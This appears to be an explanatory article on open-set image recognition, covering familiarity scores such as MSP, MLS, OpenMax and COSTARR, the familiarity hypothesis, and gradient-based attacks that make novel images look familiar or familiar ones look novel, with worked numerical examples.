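# False novelty and false familiarity attacks on open-set image recognition

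## How a classifier decides that an image is novel

Open-set image recognition is the task of naming images that belong to a fixed list of classes and flagging images that belong to none of them. Suppose ecologists train a classifier on camera photographs of red foxes, badgers and roe deer, and the camera then photographs a raccoon dog. The classifier has one output for each of the three species and none for "something else". On its own, it returns one of the three names, perhaps "badger", and may give that name a high probability. An open-set system adds a familiarity score, which should be high for the three listed species and low for anything else, and withholds the name when the score is low.

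An adversary can raise that score by slightly changing the pixels of the raccoon dog photograph, until the system classifies the animal as a badger. This error is called false familiarity. An adversary can also alter a photograph of a fox to lower its score until the system classifies the fox as an unknown animal, which is called false novelty.

In closed-set recognition, every test image belongs to a class from the training set, while in open-set recognition some test images come from other classes. A closed-set model returns probabilities over the familiar classes, and an open-set model must also return a score for whether the image belongs to any of them (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Set Recognition*). Out-of-distribution detection is a wider task that covers any input unlike the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and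 Han, 2024) gives the example of a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day. Detecting a bicycle is open-set recognition because a bicycle is a new class, but a car at night is a different problem because the class is familiar and the conditions are not.

### Logits, softmax and two familiarity scores

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, describe the usual path from image to answer. Most of the network turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the deep features φ. A final layer multiplies the features by a matrix W and produces one raw number per familiar class, z = Wφ. These raw numbers are the logits. They can be negative, and nothing forces them to add up to a particular total. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1, which serve as class probabilities:

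$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The two simplest familiarity scores come straight from these quantities. The Maximum Softmax Probability (MSP) is the largest probability and the Maximum Logit Score (MLS) is the largest logit:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c \qquad\qquad S_{\text{MLS}} = \max_c z_c$$

If a classifier gives a photograph logits of 6 for fox, 3 for badger and 1 for deer, the exponentials are about 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7. These sum to 426.2, so the probabilities are about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.947, and the maximum logit score (MLS) is 6.

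Suppose a second photograph's logits are all lower by 3, at 3, 0 and −2. Its MSP is still 0.947, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but its MLS drops to 3. MSP measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others, while MLS measures how strongly the network responds to that class. Neither score measures novelty directly. A low value only means that the evidence for the familiar classes is weak, which is the starting point of the familiarity hypothesis.

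Vaze and colleagues recommend MLS because earlier researchers noticed that novel images tend to produce deep features of smaller magnitude. Smaller features mean smaller logits, and softmax discards much of that information. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in small photographs of everyday objects and in photographs of birds. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports that logits also beat softmax probabilities in a video classifier. But the pattern may not be universal. *SmoothOperator* (2026) states that novel images tend to have *larger* features in large-scale models, and gives this as the reason that a score called PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature magnitude.

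### Thresholds and AUROC

An operator turns a score into a decision by fixing a threshold θ. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule, which returns the predicted class if the score is at least θ and "unknown" otherwise. With an MLS threshold of 5, the system labels the first photograph above as a fox and the second as unknown. With an MSP threshold of 0.9, it returns a known class for both.

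Raising θ catches more novel images and rejects more familiar ones, and the operator usually has to choose without knowing what share of future images will be novel. In face identification, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls the fixed threshold simple but brittle, since the best value shifts with the matching software and with operational and demographic conditions. Operators therefore have to work it out again for each deployment. The choice matters to ecologists too: *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) studies how it affects estimates of plankton communities. (That work also turns the scores upside down, so that a high value means unknown.)

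Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scoring rules without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random familiar image scores above a random novel one. Suppose three familiar fox photographs score 9, 7 and 4, and three novel raccoon dog photographs score 6, 3 and 2. The fox scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one fox and one raccoon dog (all but 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every novel image outscores every familiar one.

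The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If someone added 10 to all six scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.89, but a system with a threshold of 5 would accept every raccoon dog. An attack can therefore defeat a deployed system without changing the AUROC. The AUROC also doesn't measure whether a fox accepted as familiar is labelled "fox" or "badger".

Papers disagree on which outcome counts as "positive". In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) count novel images as positives, so their false positive is a familiar image, such as a fox, that the system flags as unknown. For van den Bergh and colleagues, a false positive is a novel image, such as a raccoon dog, that the system accepts. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) use "false positive" for a familiar image that the system classifies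 incorrectly and "false negative" for a novel image that it accepts. A false positive rate in one paper may therefore measure the opposite error from a false positive rate in another. The terms "false familiarity" and "false novelty" avoid this ambiguity.

### OpenMax

MSP and MLS leave the network unchanged, whereas Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, adds an output for an "unknown" class. It works on the activation vector, their name for the values that enter the softmax. For each familiar class, OpenMax averages the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly, then measures how far each of those images lies from the average. It fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in their main experiments). The fitted distribution converts a new image's distance from the average into a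 probability that the image is an outlier for that class. At test time, OpenMax calculates this probability for the ten or so highest-scoring classes and lowers their activations accordingly, with the strongest correction for the top class. The amount it removes becomes the activation of the "unknown" class, and softmax is applied to all the classes, including this one. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold. Later implementations vary in detail. For example, Bisgin and colleagues measure the distances in the deep features, one layer earlier.

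Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from familiar classes, 15,000 from novel classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are unrecognisable but which networks classify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold. The benefit is less clear on wildlife images. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports an AUROC for OpenMax of 0.925 on African animals and 0.916 on Swedish ones, against 0.931 and 0.912 for plain MSP.

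### Is an ordinary classifier good enough?

By 2021 researchers had proposed several more elaborate methods and claimed large gains over MSP for most of them. Vaze and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair because the MSP baseline used a poorly trained classifier. They trained three methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on familiar classes and AUROC. They then improved the ordinary classifier's training with more passes over the data, stronger random alteration of the training images and softened target labels.

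TinyImageNet, with 20 familiar classes and 180 novel ones, was the hardest of their standard benchmarks. The published AUROC of MSP there was 0.577. Better training raised it to 0.827, and switching to MLS raised it to 0.830. ARPL+CS, a leading dedicated method that trains against artificially generated "confusing" samples, reached 0.825 with the improved training. Across all six benchmarks, the averages of MLS and ARPL+CS differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement on TinyImageNet thus came from training, but switching from MSP to MLS mattered more on CIFAR10, where it raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936.

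Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on calibration, which is how closely a network's probabilities match how often it is right. A network that makes fewer errors on test images should also be better calibrated, which makes its low-confidence answers a more reliable sign that something is wrong.

Later work supports the case for simple logit scores, with some exceptions. Wang and colleagues compared many scoring rules and found MLS and the closely related energy score the most dependable. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on real examples of outliers, did better than ordinary training on most of their small benchmarks but lost that advantage on large ones. Van den Bergh and colleagues likewise found that small-scale results with outlier training data do not predict large-scale results. The wildlife comparison, which did not include MLS, shows how much a method's advantage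 can depend on the data. NNGuide, which compares each image with stored training examples, beat MSP by 0.978 to 0.912 on the Swedish animals but was no better than MSP on the African ones.

The link between accuracy and detection has been less consistent. The 2026 study of video classifiers found that the two were correlated. But Vaze and colleagues had already found that the correlation weakened when they compared different architectures on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 familiar classes. It fell to 0.88 for novel classes close to the familiar ones and 0.63 for distant ones. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy and detection were inversely related on large datasets.

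In the most controlled test, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026, *One Model, Many Behaviors*) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of one architecture, ResNet-50, each trained differently on the same images. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original training recipe, and then declined slightly. Some modern recipes, such as those that blend two training images into one, narrow the range of the largest logits, so these logits overlap more between familiar and novel images. The test images included handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures as well as novel classes, but the rise and fall appeared in every category. A more accurate classifier is therefore not necessarily a better novelty detector, though MLS on a well-trained network remains a strong baseline and a sensible target for attack research.

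### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image that alters a network's output. Bendale and Boult give an example in which a network labels a photograph of a hammerhead shark as a scuba diver after nearly invisible changes to its pixels. Random noise of the same size would rarely do this, so the attacker has to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

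"Small" needs a definition, and the usual one is a limit ε (epsilon) on the change to any single pixel value. If x is the original image and x<sup>adv</sup> the altered one, the condition is

$$\|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where the norm on the left is simply the largest change anywhere in the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.04 allows each value to move by 4% of the full range, about 10 steps on the common scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every pixel, so long as no pixel changes by more than ε.

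The standard attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's parameters θ (not the threshold, which is also written θ) and can use them to compute gradients. In training, engineers use gradients to work out how to change the parameters. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of some objective L with respect to the image. This gradient has one number for each pixel value, the rate at which L rises as that value rises.

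The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this gradient once:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left[\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Here y is the image's label. Each pixel value goes up by ε where the gradient is positive and down by ε where it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size. For small changes L is almost linear, so each value contributes roughly its gradient times its change. If no value may change by more than ε, L therefore rises most when every value changes by the full ε in the direction that increases L. With three pixel values whose gradients are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and an ε of 0.04, the changes are +0.04, −0.04 and +0.04, and the expected rise in L is 0.04 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.032. This is a small rise, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 such values, and their contributions add up.

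The straight-line approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, and one big step may miss a better route. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) therefore takes several steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{\text{adv}}_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\!\left\{x^{\text{adv}}_n + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left[\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}_n, y)\right]\right\}, \qquad x^{\text{adv}}_0 = x$$

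If a step moves a pixel value more than ε from the original, the clip operation sets it back to the limit. With ε at 0.04 and α at 0.01, a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after four steps, but a value can reverse direction if its gradient changes sign.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Its update is

$$x^{\text{adv}}_{n+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{\text{adv}}_n + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left[\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}_n, y)\right]\right)$$

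where Π returns the nearest image within the ε limit. For a limit on each pixel value, that projection is identical to BIM's clipping. The practical difference is that PGD commonly starts from a random point inside the limit instead of from the original image, and attackers often repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result. Enevoldsen and colleagues use another iterative variant, built on an optimiser called RPROP, which adjusts the step size separately for each pixel value as the attack proceeds. All of these cost more computation than FGSM, roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

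The original FGSM uses the network's training loss as L, so a step uphill makes the correct label less likely. The update rules work with any objective whose gradient the attacker can compute. Open-set attacks need this flexibility because the ordinary training loss is undefined for a novel image, such as a raccoon dog shown to a network whose only labels are fox, badger and deer. The attacker can target the familiarity score itself, for instance by making L the largest logit. The attacker then steps uphill to make a novel image look familiar, or reverses the sign and steps downhill to make a familiar one look novel.

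## Novelty detected as missing familiarity

A classifier trained on foxes, badgers and deer could give a photograph of a raccoon dog a low familiarity score because it responds to something new in the image or because it finds too few of the features it learned. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that the maximum logit score (MLS) works mainly because familiar features are missing. On this account, the raccoon dog's distinctive features contribute almost nothing to its low score.

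### Why missing features lower the logit

Each deep feature in φ is the output of a detector that responds to some pattern in the image. For a single class k, the product Wφ is a weighted sum of these activations:

$$z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\varphi_j$$

Here w<sub>kj</sub> is the weight of feature j for class k. In the simplest case, a detector returns a positive number when its pattern is present and zero otherwise, and training gives it a positive weight for the classes it supports.

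Suppose the fox class has a weight of 1.5 for reddish fur, 1 for a bushy tail and 1 for pointed ears. A fox photograph activates these detectors at 2, 2 and 1, so its fox logit is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A raccoon dog activates them at 0, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a fox logit of 2. If its badger and deer logits are low for the same reason, the largest logit is low and the system flags the animal as unknown, even though no logit includes a term for what makes a raccoon dog different from foxes, badgers and deer.

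In real networks, some weights are negative and one detector may respond to a mixture of patterns, so Dietterich and Guyer had to check whether this account holds in practice.

### Evidence from feature activations

For their first check, they trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. Images from the familiar classes formed six clusters away from the centre of the feature space, while the novel images were mostly near the centre. Familiar images averaged about 10 features with an activation above 1, and novel images averaged about 6. The gap appeared at every threshold except the lowest ones. This difference helps explain why Vaze and colleagues found smaller feature magnitudes for novel images, but it doesn't show whether the missing features describe the object or its background.

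Dietterich and Guyer therefore turned to PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. They treated eight classes as familiar, including dogs, birds and trains, and seven as novel, including cats, buses and sofas. PASCAL supplied only 3,794 suitable photographs, so they added 295,434 from matching ImageNet classes. They made a copy of each photograph with the object heavily blurred and the background untouched. If a feature's activation changes between the two versions, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. The test can miss features that respond only to the object's outline, which the blur leaves in place.

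A feature is a "presence" feature if its average activation for a class falls by more than 0.02 when the object is blurry, and an "absence" feature if that activation rises by more than 0.02. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight, which makes four types. For the fox class, a reddish-fur detector with a positive weight would be a positive presence feature. A detector of bare undergrowth might be a negative absence feature, because it becomes more active when the fox disappears and counts against "fox".

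For each novel image, Dietterich and Guyer compared every feature's contribution to the logit with its average contribution in familiar images of that class:

$$\delta_j = \overline{w_{kj}\,\varphi_j} - w_{kj}\,\varphi_j$$

A positive δ means the feature made the novel image's logit lower than usual. The table gives the totals for image 838, which had the lowest MLS of the 857 novel images.

| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurry | Weight | Reduction in the logit of image 838 |
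|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.130 |

Positive presence features account for about 83% of the total. Image 838 is an extreme case, but these features explained nearly all of the variation in score across the 857 images. The novel images with the highest scores activated these features more strongly than an average familiar image did.

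The negative absence figure fits the hypothesis less well. It comes from detectors that usually have low activation when a familiar object is present but are more active here, which one could also describe as a response to something unexpected. Dietterich and Guyer count it as missing familiarity because low activation of these detectors is part of the normal pattern for a familiar object. Even if it is counted as a response to something unexpected, the figure for missing presence features is more than five times as large.

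### Comparisons with other scores and training data

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them. One was that MLS should beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. That method weights features the same way for every class, whereas a logit uses only the features that matter for its own class. On CIFAR-10, MLS reached an AUROC of 0.883 and the Mahalanobis method 0.597. On the harder of two ImageNet tests, the figures were 0.732 and 0.515.

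The same experiments included DICE, which keeps only the 10% of final-layer weights with the largest positive contributions and sets the rest to zero. DICE came within 0.05 of MLS in all five comparisons, as expected if a small set of positive features carries most of the signal.

They also predicted that training on extra classes would help, because the network would learn more informative features. With ten familiar and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The score still used only the ten familiar logits, and novel images still activated fewer features than familiar ones. This result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the blurring experiment, since extra training data can improve a classifier in many ways.

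*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) gives some indirect support using a different method. For a network trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect as outliers than noisy images, which share fewer features with digits.

Dietterich and Guyer think that reliance on familiarity may be unavoidable when the training data contains no novel classes. They compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. They think dedicated open-set methods such as ARPL+CS have the same problem, because these methods mostly move familiar images further from the centre of the feature space. They suggest training a separate detector for any "interesting" image content. A region that this detector flagged but that activated few learned features might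 then contain a novel object.

### Errors that need no attacker

If a low score only means that familiar features are missing, anything that hides those features can cause false novelty. A fox half hidden behind a tree, for example, could fall below the threshold. The blurred PASCAL photographs provided a test of this remaining prediction, since heavy blur acts like extreme occlusion. The AUROC was 0.671 when both familiar and novel objects were sharp, but fell to 0.540, close to chance, when Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects.

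The opposite error can occur when a fox and a raccoon dog appear in the same photograph. The fox activates all the usual fox features, so the largest logit stays high and the system misses the raccoon dog. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

A novel animal can also have most of the familiar features itself. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where the classifier confidently mistakes a novel class for a similar familiar one. They measured similarity by counting the steps up the taxonomic tree to the nearest shared group. A corsac fox is one step ("1-hop") from a red fox because they share a genus, while a raccoon dog is two steps away because it shares only the family.

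Lang and colleagues trained networks on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species and tested them on novel species at each distance. At one step, MLS had an AUROC of only 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Detection was much better for distant groups, except that plants and fungi, at seven steps, were harder to detect than animals at six. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, which would make them partly familiar.

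Other scores have the same problem. In tests with groups of five networks, MLS reached 0.701 on the closest bird species, while a score based on disagreement between the networks reached 0.670 and one based on the nearest training image reached 0.641.

To discourage features that related species share, Lang and colleagues trained networks to recognise species while making the genus, family or order harder to read from the features. For single networks, this raised the one-step AUROC from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds and from 0.753 to 0.766 for insects, but it made distant groups harder to detect. Encouraging the network to learn the taxonomic groups instead gave similar scores of 0.693 and 0.766. The small gains are therefore weak evidence that shared features caused the trap, and most of the difficulty remains.

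### The attenuation hypothesis

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, accept that logit scores respond to missing familiar features, but they explain this differently. Their attenuation hypothesis is that the deep features do contain information about novelty, but the final layer discards much of it.

Suppose a raccoon dog strongly activates a detector, with a value of 3, but that detector's weight for "fox" is only 0.01. The detector then adds just 0.03 to the fox logit. Small weights like this help the network tell familiar classes apart, since a pattern that matters for deer is often irrelevant to foxes. But they also hide unusual activations that could reveal a novel animal. If those activations are large enough, they can still produce a high logit for the wrong class despite the small weights.

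Rabinowitz and colleagues' score, COSTARR, therefore uses the features both before and after weighting. For the class m with the largest logit, it joins the two lists into one vector:

$$C_m(x) = [\,\varphi,\; w_m \odot \varphi\,]$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its own weight, without adding up the results. COSTARR compares this vector with μ<sub>m</sub>, the average vector for training images that the network correctly assigned to class m:

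$$S(x) = \lambda_m(x)\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\!\left(C_m(x), \mu_m\right)\right)$$

Here λ<sub>m</sub> is the largest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If λ<sub>m</sub> is 0.8, an image with a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, while one with a cosine of 0 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. MLS could not separate these two images because they have the same largest logit.

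For one ImageNet class, Rabinowitz and colleagues report an average logit of 8.959 for familiar images and 8.143 for the novel images that the network most confidently assigned to the class. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

In tests on five networks with 1,000 familiar ImageNet classes, COSTARR had the highest accuracy at a preset threshold on every network and all four main sets of novel images. One of these sets, NINCO, was built to avoid overlap with the ImageNet classes. On NINCO, the AUROC with ResNet-50 was 0.816 for COSTARR and 0.729 for MLS. With Hiera-H, a newer and more accurate network, it was 0.907 for COSTARR and 0.786 for MLS. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) also beat MLS on NINCO with all five networks, so the advantage of MLS over MSP in smaller benchmarks doesn't always carry over.

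The case for using both lists of features is less clear. Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the score and measured how well each version classified familiar images while rejecting novel ones. On Hiera-H with NINCO, the full score reached 0.812, compared with 0.809 for the unweighted features alone and 0.807 for the weighted features alone. The gap was much larger on ResNet-50, where the full score reached 0.699 and the weighted features alone reached 0.365. But the reduced versions also chose the class by similarity instead of by the largest logit, so some of that gap may come from misclassifying familiar images.

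The two hypotheses differ most on whether the unweighted features are useful. The poor results of the Mahalanobis method, which uses those features, suggest that they add little. COSTARR's results suggest that they help when they are compared with the predicted class's average, at least on large pretrained networks. However, the cosine falls both when expected features are missing and when unexpected ones are present, so a better AUROC for COSTARR doesn't show which of these the score detects.

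Researchers also disagree about whether novel images produce smaller features. Smaller activations for novel images are part of the evidence for the familiarity hypothesis, but Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern. Even within one network, some familiar classes have smaller features than novel images and others have larger ones.

*Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) later applied the idea to text. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test adversarial images, so it is unknown whether COSTARR is harder to attack than MLS. An attacker would have to change both the feature vector's direction and the largest logit, but with white-box access they could compute gradients for both.

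### The prediction about adversarial attacks

Dietterich and Guyer predicted how attacks on MLS would turn out, but did not run any. They expected that existing methods such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would make it "very easy" to raise at least one logit and so hide a novel image. They were more cautious about false novelty, writing only that it "may" be possible to lower enough logits to cause false alarms.

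The difference makes sense because MLS takes the maximum logit. If a raccoon dog has logits of 3, 2 and 1 and the threshold is 5, an attacker can raise any one of the three above 5. If a fox has logits of 6, 5.5 and 1, lowering the fox logit to 4 is not enough, because the badger logit is still 5.5. Dietterich and Guyer also mention hiding a novel object by adding familiar features to the background, without altering the object itself.

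The prediction doesn't specify whether the attacker knows which images are novel. An attacker without that knowledge may raise the scores of both foxes and raccoon dogs, which could leave the order of the scores, and so the AUROC, almost unchanged. Enevoldsen and colleagues later tested the prediction for attackers with and without this knowledge.

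## Making a novel image look familiar

Suppose the system correctly flags a photograph of a raccoon dog as unknown. A false familiarity attack looks for a slightly altered version that the system accepts. If F is the set of familiar classes, y the true class, S the familiarity score and θ the threshold, the attack succeeds when

$$y \notin F, \qquad S(x) < \theta, \qquad S(x^{\text{adv}}) \ge \theta, \qquad \|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

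The system then gives the raccoon dog the name of a familiar class, and it doesn't matter which one.

The condition S(x) < θ excludes novel images that the system accepts without any attack, as in the familiarity trap. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) describe the same problem in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP, a network that matches images with text, assigned nearly all images of the unknown class "keyboard" to the known class "computer". Such images need no attack, so they shouldn't count as successful attacks. When researchers measure attacks by AUROC, there is no threshold to cross, so the attacker raises the score as far as ε allows.

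### How it differs from related attacks

Most attacks on image classifiers try to make the network mistake one familiar class for another, such as a fox for a badger. An open-set system that accepts the altered fox photograph correctly treats the animal as familiar but misnames it. The attack may even lower the familiarity score. If the fox logit is 6 and the badger logit is 5.5, lowering the fox logit to 5.4 changes the answer to "badger" and reduces the maximum logit score (MLS) from 6 to 5.5.

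In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. Suppose again that the raccoon dog has logits of 3 for fox, 2 for badger and 1 for deer, and that the MLS threshold is 5. To get "deer", the attacker has to raise that logit by at least 4 and keep it above the other two. For false familiarity, raising the fox logit by 2 is enough. Enevoldsen and colleagues compare the two kinds of attack because both raise the logit of a wrong class, but false familiarity gives the attacker more ways to succeed.

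Bendale and Boult treat fooling images, such as abstract patterns or static, separately from images of unknown classes and from adversarial images. A system that labels static "fox" has also failed to reject something unfamiliar, but this doesn't prove that an attacker could disguise a photograph of a raccoon dog as a known class. The raccoon dog has fur, legs and a face that the network may already respond to.

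### Three objectives for the attacker

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested three quantities that an attacker could maximise:

$$L_{\max} = \max_c z_c \qquad L_{\text{2-norm}} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_c z_c^2} \qquad L_{\text{log-MSP}} = \log \max_c p_c$$

Each can serve as L in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or in an iterative attack. If m is the class with the largest logit, the gradients with respect to the image are

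$$\nabla L_{\max} = \nabla z_m$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{2-norm}} = \frac{1}{\|z\|_2}\sum_c z_c \nabla z_c$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{log-MSP}} = (1-p_m)\nabla z_m - \sum_{c \ne m} p_c \nabla z_c$$

The first gradient depends only on the largest logit, so the attacker strengthens features that raise that logit and weakens features that lower it. For the raccoon dog, this could mean making the detector for reddish fur respond slightly more. The attacker doesn't need to remove anything that makes the animal a raccoon dog. In an iterative attack, another class may have the largest logit after a few steps, and the gradient then depends on that one instead. But the method can miss an easier attack if the second-ranked class's logit would respond more strongly to small pixel changes.

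The 2-norm gradient includes every logit, weighted by its value. If the logits are 3, 2 and 1, with fox the highest and deer the lowest, the attack pushes all three up and gives the fox logit three times the weight of the deer logit.

The third objective is the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It comes from ODIN, a detector that perturbs images in an attempt to separate novel ones from familiar ones more clearly. The softmax formula gives

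$$\log p_m = \log \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = z_m - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term is called the log-sum-exp of the logits. An attacker can increase the difference by raising the top logit or lowering the others. For logits of 3, 2 and 1, the log-sum-exp is about 3.41, so log-MSP is −0.41 and MSP is 0.665. If the attacker lowers the badger and deer logits from 2 and 1 to 0 and −1, the log-sum-exp falls to 3.07 and MSP rises to 0.936, but MLS is still 3. A system with an MSP threshold of 0.9 now accepts the raccoon dog, while one with an MLS threshold of 5 still rejects it.

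Bendale and Boult used this effect to explain why fooling images often have very low activations for many classes.

The logarithm itself does not change the direction of an FGSM step. Log-MSP rises whenever MSP rises, so the two gradients have the same signs, and FGSM uses only the signs.

Unlike the other two objectives, the 2-norm also grows when a negative logit becomes more negative, which does nothing to make an image look familiar. Suppose the logits are 3 for fox, 1 for badger and −5 for deer, and brightening one pixel value raises the fox and deer logits at the same rate of 10. The fox term gives a weight of 3 × 10 = 30 in favour of brightening and the deer term gives −5 × 10 = −50 against it, so the attack darkens the pixel. Darkening it by 0.04 lowers the fox logit to 2.6 and the deer logit to −5.4. This raises the norm from 5.92 to 6.08 but makes the raccoon dog look less familiar.

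Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that the attack would fail when the logit with the largest absolute value is negative, but report that this rarely happened in their experiments. Failure also depends on the pixels. If a pixel value affects only the fox logit, the attack still moves it in the right direction.

### One step on three pixel values

The choice of objective can decide which system an attack defeats. In this invented example, the raccoon dog again has logits of 3, 2 and 1. The attacker may change three pixel values by up to 0.04 each, and the deer logit doesn't depend on any of them. The gradients are much larger than usual to make up for there being only three pixel values to change.

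| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the fox logit | 30 | −10 | 15 |
| Gradient of the badger logit | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Gradient of the largest logit | 30 | −10 | 15 |
| Gradient of the 2-norm | 26.7 | −8.0 | 33.4 |
| Gradient of log-MSP | 8.8 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

Under all three objectives, the attacker raises the first value and lowers the second. Raising the third value increases the fox logit but increases the badger logit much faster. An attack on the largest logit or the 2-norm therefore raises the third value, but an attack on log-MSP lowers it, because raising it would reduce the fox's lead over the badger.

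If the logits change linearly, one FGSM step on the largest logit raises the fox logit by 0.04 × (30 + 10 + 15) = 2.2, to 5.2. The badger logit rises by 1.8, to 3.8. The step on the 2-norm has the same signs, so it gives the same result. MLS is now above a threshold of 5, but MSP is only 0.79.

The step on log-MSP raises the fox logit by 0.04 × (30 + 10 − 15) = 1, to 4, and lowers the badger logit by 1.4, to 0.6. MSP reaches 0.92 and passes a threshold of 0.9, but MLS is still below its threshold. In this example, each attack only gets the score it was designed for past its threshold. A larger ε could let either attack get both scores past their thresholds.

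### An early attack on OpenMax

Bendale and Boult argued that OpenMax is harder to deceive because it also checks an image's distance from the class averages. An attacker who wants an image to pass as a goldfish in a system with 1,000 classes has to raise the goldfish score while keeping the other 999 scores in roughly their usual relation to it. They hoped that any image that did all this would look like a goldfish to people too.

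In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) tested this on GoogLeNet, a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. Eight of their twelve images were photographs of familiar things, including a bee, a guitar and a submarine. OpenMax classified the other four, two fooling patterns and two images of random noise, as unknown.

Their attack sets a target t for the full list of logits and reduces the squared distance to it:

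$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t - z(x)\|_2^2$$

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of this distance and scales it so that no pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 255, changes by more than 1. The attack stops when the network outputs the desired class, and counts as a failure if that takes more than 500 steps. Rozsa and colleagues tried two kinds of target. The generic one was 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other. The second was the average activation vector that OpenMax stores for the desired class.

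They tried to get each of the four unknown images classified as each of the 1,000 known classes. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against OpenMax.

| Starting image | Generic target | OpenMax's class average |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern | 81.8% | 98.2% |
| Second pattern | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| First noise image | 79.3% | 95.6% |
| Second noise image | 75.3% | 95.1% |

The generic target probably did worse because it doesn't resemble the activations of any real class. A photograph of a goldfish usually produces moderate activations for other fish, but this target pushes them all towards −100. OpenMax measures how far the whole vector is from the goldfish average, and that distance may still be large when the goldfish logit is high. The class-average target reduces it directly.

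Class averages aren't always the better target. Against the same network with ordinary softmax, the generic target did better, succeeding in 99.0% to 99.9% of attempts on these four images, compared with 95.0% to 97.9% for the class averages. OpenMax offered some protection against an attacker who ignored its scoring rule, but almost none against one who used it. The attacker may not need OpenMax's stored averages. Rozsa and colleagues expect that averaging the activations of several correctly classified images would work about as well, though they didn't test this.

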